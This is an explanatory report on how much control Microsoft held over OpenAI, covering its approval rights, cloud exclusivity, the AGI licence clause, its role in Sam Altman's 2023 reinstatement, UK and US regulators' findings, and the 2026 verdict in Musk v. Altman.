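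The nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft. Mira Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft would hardly have learned of the dismissal this way if it had controlled OpenAI.

The best evidence that Microsoft had some control is an OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits. Microsoft's first investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, dissolution, distributions to partners and changes to the company's structure. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent and no other limited partner's.

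If $1 billion was 85% of the capital, the other partners had put in about $176 million. If they had added nothing more, Microsoft's share would have risen to almost 99% once it had invested $13 billion. According to GeekWire, Wetter testified at the trial that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the capital, which fits this estimate, and held effective approval rights over major transactions.

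These rights let Microsoft veto a merger but not order one, because the nonprofit's management company still ran the business. The CMA described Microsoft's vetoes as mostly typical protections for a financial investor. A merger or restructuring could wipe out such an investor's claim on profits. But the vetoes also gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position later, when OpenAI needed to change its structure to raise more money.

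Wetter added that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. This is weak evidence of restraint, because OpenAI had good reason to settle terms with Microsoft before requesting approval.

### Cloud, technology and staff

Microsoft's commercial rights probably mattered more from day to day. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure and buy dedicated supercomputers from Microsoft. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and work with companies that used other clouds. The published decision leaves out most of the examples because they are commercially confidential.

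Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology. This meant that rivals such as Google could not license it, but OpenAI could still use and sell its own work. In 2019 only Microsoft could commercialise what the partnership produced. The 2021 agreements let OpenAI do some of this as well.

The 2023 terms let Microsoft place its engineers inside OpenAI. According to Luciano-Adams, it could embed 20 in the first three years, and Nadella acknowledged that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would be Microsoft employees. A Local News Matters report carried by Piedmont Exedra instead describes the ratio as a future entitlement to one Microsoft employee for every ten at OpenAI. The two accounts are consistent if the ratio was to replace the fixed number after three years. Embedded engineers would have given Microsoft detailed knowledge of OpenAI's methods but no authority over its plans.

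The prospect of further investment also gave Microsoft influence. In notes from 2022 that GeekWire describes, Murati wrote that $100 million in revenue was the goal people at OpenAI cited most that year. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that much revenue before investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort.

OpenAI also sometimes acted independently of Microsoft. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which competed for Microsoft's business customers, and it later agreed to put ChatGPT into Apple's devices, though the CMA noted that Microsoft seems to have been content with the Apple deal. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA's published text does not give the reason.

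### The AGI clause

The licence gave OpenAI one strong protection. Microsoft had no right to technology that qualified as AGI, and it would lose access to future models if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI. Like the cap on profits, the clause was meant to end Microsoft's rights if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders had imagined.

How useful the clause was to OpenAI depended on the definition of AGI. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the agreement added a financial test to OpenAI's public definition. The systems had to generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and the 2023 technology agreement was due to end in 2030. The board could hardly have used the clause before then if OpenAI had to earn the money first. It had more discretion if a system only had to be capable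 of earning that much, but Microsoft could have disputed the forecast.

The threshold is close to Microsoft's $92 billion cap. The early investors' caps of about $13 billion bring the total to $105 billion. The test may therefore have been designed to keep the technology available to Microsoft until OpenAI could pay its first investors in full, although neither company has published the test's wording.

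Accounts of the trial disagree about whether the 2023 licence covered AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that Steven Molo, questioning Nadella, described the 2023 terms as now including AGI. According to the Piedmont Exedra report on the same day's testimony, the early agreements excluded AGI and the 2025 restructuring added it.

The second account is almost certainly right. The CMA examined the 2023 agreement and found that it excluded technology relating to AGI, to which OpenAI kept exclusive rights. Nolan likewise reported that access to AGI models was part of the October 2025 deal. Luciano-Adams probably attached a 2025 term to the 2023 agreement. In the same article, Luciano-Adams also credits the "2023 partnership" with making the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in the world, which happened only with the recapitalisation.

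A source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. Taken literally, this contradicts the CMA. But the source may have meant that no system was likely to pass the $100 billion test before then, in which case the exclusion for AGI existed but made little practical difference.

### November 2023

Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it could offer everyone at OpenAI another job. By Saturday evening, a day after the dismissal, its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring the OpenAI team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and he was back by Tuesday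 night.

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff "changed the calculus for us". According to Luciano-Adams, Toner said it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement. Toner had lost the dispute and may have been inclined to stress outside pressure. But Ilya Sutskever, who also voted for the dismissal and then changed his mind, testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. Microsoft's existing licence and supercomputers presumably also made the threat more credible, since the staff could have resumed much of their work at Microsoft.

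Nadella gave a different reason for the offer. He testified that employees were already planning to quit and that he did not want recruiters to poach them. That is plausible, and Microsoft had billions of dollars to protect, but the offer had the same effect on the board whatever the reason for it.

Microsoft's executives then helped choose the new directors. Altman asked them about candidates in a text thread on 21 November, and GeekWire identified many of the names from an unredacted copy. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors. Those ties gave Microsoft, but not a charity, a reason to reject them. Neither joined the board. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later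 became a director.

Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Microsoft was "essentially choosing the board members of the nonprofit". The thread shows less influence than that. Altman proposed all three members of the initial board: Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who was already a director. Brad Smith objected to Summers as "too risky", but Summers joined anyway, after Altman had asked whether Microsoft could live with the choice. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, but Microsoft's objections carried weight because Altman was looking for a board that Microsoft would accept.

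### The regulators' findings

These events led the CMA to open its investigation in December 2023. British merger law distinguishes three levels of control. A company has "material influence" if it can affect another's policy, for instance through a veto. It has "de facto control" if it can determine that policy without owning a majority, and legal control if it holds a controlling interest. The CMA can review a move from a lower level to a higher one.

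Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It was too late for the CMA to review that step, so the question was whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. The CMA had already considered the $10 billion investment, which Semafor and Fortune had reported, when Microsoft sent it a briefing note in February 2023. It had concluded that the new agreements did not change Microsoft's level of influence.

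In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It said Microsoft had influenced Altman's return but had not driven it. Altman might not have come back without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organised their own petition, and the CMA found that Microsoft's part in choosing the new board was not decisive.

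OpenAI's position changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name, and giving examples of how Microsoft had used this leverage. OpenAI was by then planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a motive to present Microsoft as overbearing. It also had a motive for its earlier denial, because a finding of control could have exposed the whole partnership to review.

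The CMA based its decision partly on changes in the preceding months. OpenAI had found new investors, and in January 2025 Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive right to supply computing power. The CMA was judging whether Microsoft "currently" controlled OpenAI, and its answer might have been less clear a year earlier. It did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI to those that Amazon and Google had with Anthropic, another AI developer. FTC staff found that the cloud companies had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees". They applied no legal test and warned that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis.

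The FTC withheld the names behind many of its findings to protect trade secrets, so those findings are of limited use as evidence about Microsoft. For example, one unnamed developer could not release a model on its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. The FTC does mention that Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, a position that lasted from December 2023 to July 2024. It also notes that one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. His dual role gave Microsoft a connection to the board, though he also had his own ties to OpenAI as an early backer.

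### The veto in use, and the looser terms that followed

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring was the clearest example of how Microsoft's approval rights affected the company. A large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing its recapitalisation by the end of the year. Wetter testified that the recapitalisation was a Major Decision, so Microsoft could have blocked both the recapitalisation and the financing. Nolan reported that talks with Microsoft took nearly a year and were the main obstacle to the restructuring.

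Much of the argument was about what OpenAI was worth. According to GeekWire, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, and Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A lower valuation favored Microsoft, because its capped claim would then be a larger share of the company. The two sides settled on 32.5% for Microsoft, before dilution from SoftBank's investment. At Goldman's valuation, that share was worth $115 billion, slightly more than Microsoft's cap after one annual increase. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reached AGI.

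A veto can therefore be valuable without giving its holder control. Microsoft could demand something in return for its consent, but it could not impose a structure of its own. It also made concessions, giving up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new cloud business in exchange for OpenAI's commitment to spend $250 billion on Azure. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud division.

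The October 2025 terms also meant that OpenAI's board could no longer declare AGI on its own; an independent panel had to confirm it. That finding still affected some rights. For example, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to Lockwood's notes on the companies' announcement.

Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controlled the new corporation, even though Microsoft held slightly more shares than the nonprofit. Toberoff questioned this because almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, and he said Microsoft had vetted them. That is true of at most some of them, since four of the eight current directors are not among the names GeekWire lists from the 2023 thread.

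On 27 April 2026 the companies loosened the arrangement further. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but OpenAI could now license the same technology to others and sell its products on any cloud. The new terms, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in a blog post, have OpenAI pay Microsoft a revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this that the AGI clause no longer applies, and GeekWire also reports that the companies removed it.

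Three months later, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership "again". It gives the same terms as in April: a non-exclusive licence to 2032, freedom to use other clouds and a cap on OpenAI's payments. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an August report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, mentions no revision after April. The July article was very probably a late account of the April changes.

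### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, and Microsoft of aiding and abetting them. His lawyers argued that Microsoft's approval rights gave it effective control over OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. They also relied on an email Scott sent in March 2018, before Microsoft invested. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans, and could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for-profit thing on its back".

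Scott testified that he had been asking whether OpenAI was entitled to pursue those plans, and that the donor he meant was Hoffman, who later invested in the business. Microsoft maintained that it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances that the partnership would not violate anyone's rights. Even a verdict against Microsoft might not have settled whether it controlled OpenAI, since a company can help a charity's managers breach a trust without controlling the charity.

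On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the statute of limitations barred both claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. They therefore did not need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said that substantial evidence supported it. The court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, Fortune (2026) reported, and Microsoft welcomed the decision to reject the claims "as untimely".

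Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He is right that the jury did not decide the merits, since the verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. To get a ruling on Microsoft's role, Musk would first have to overturn their finding that he waited too long to sue.
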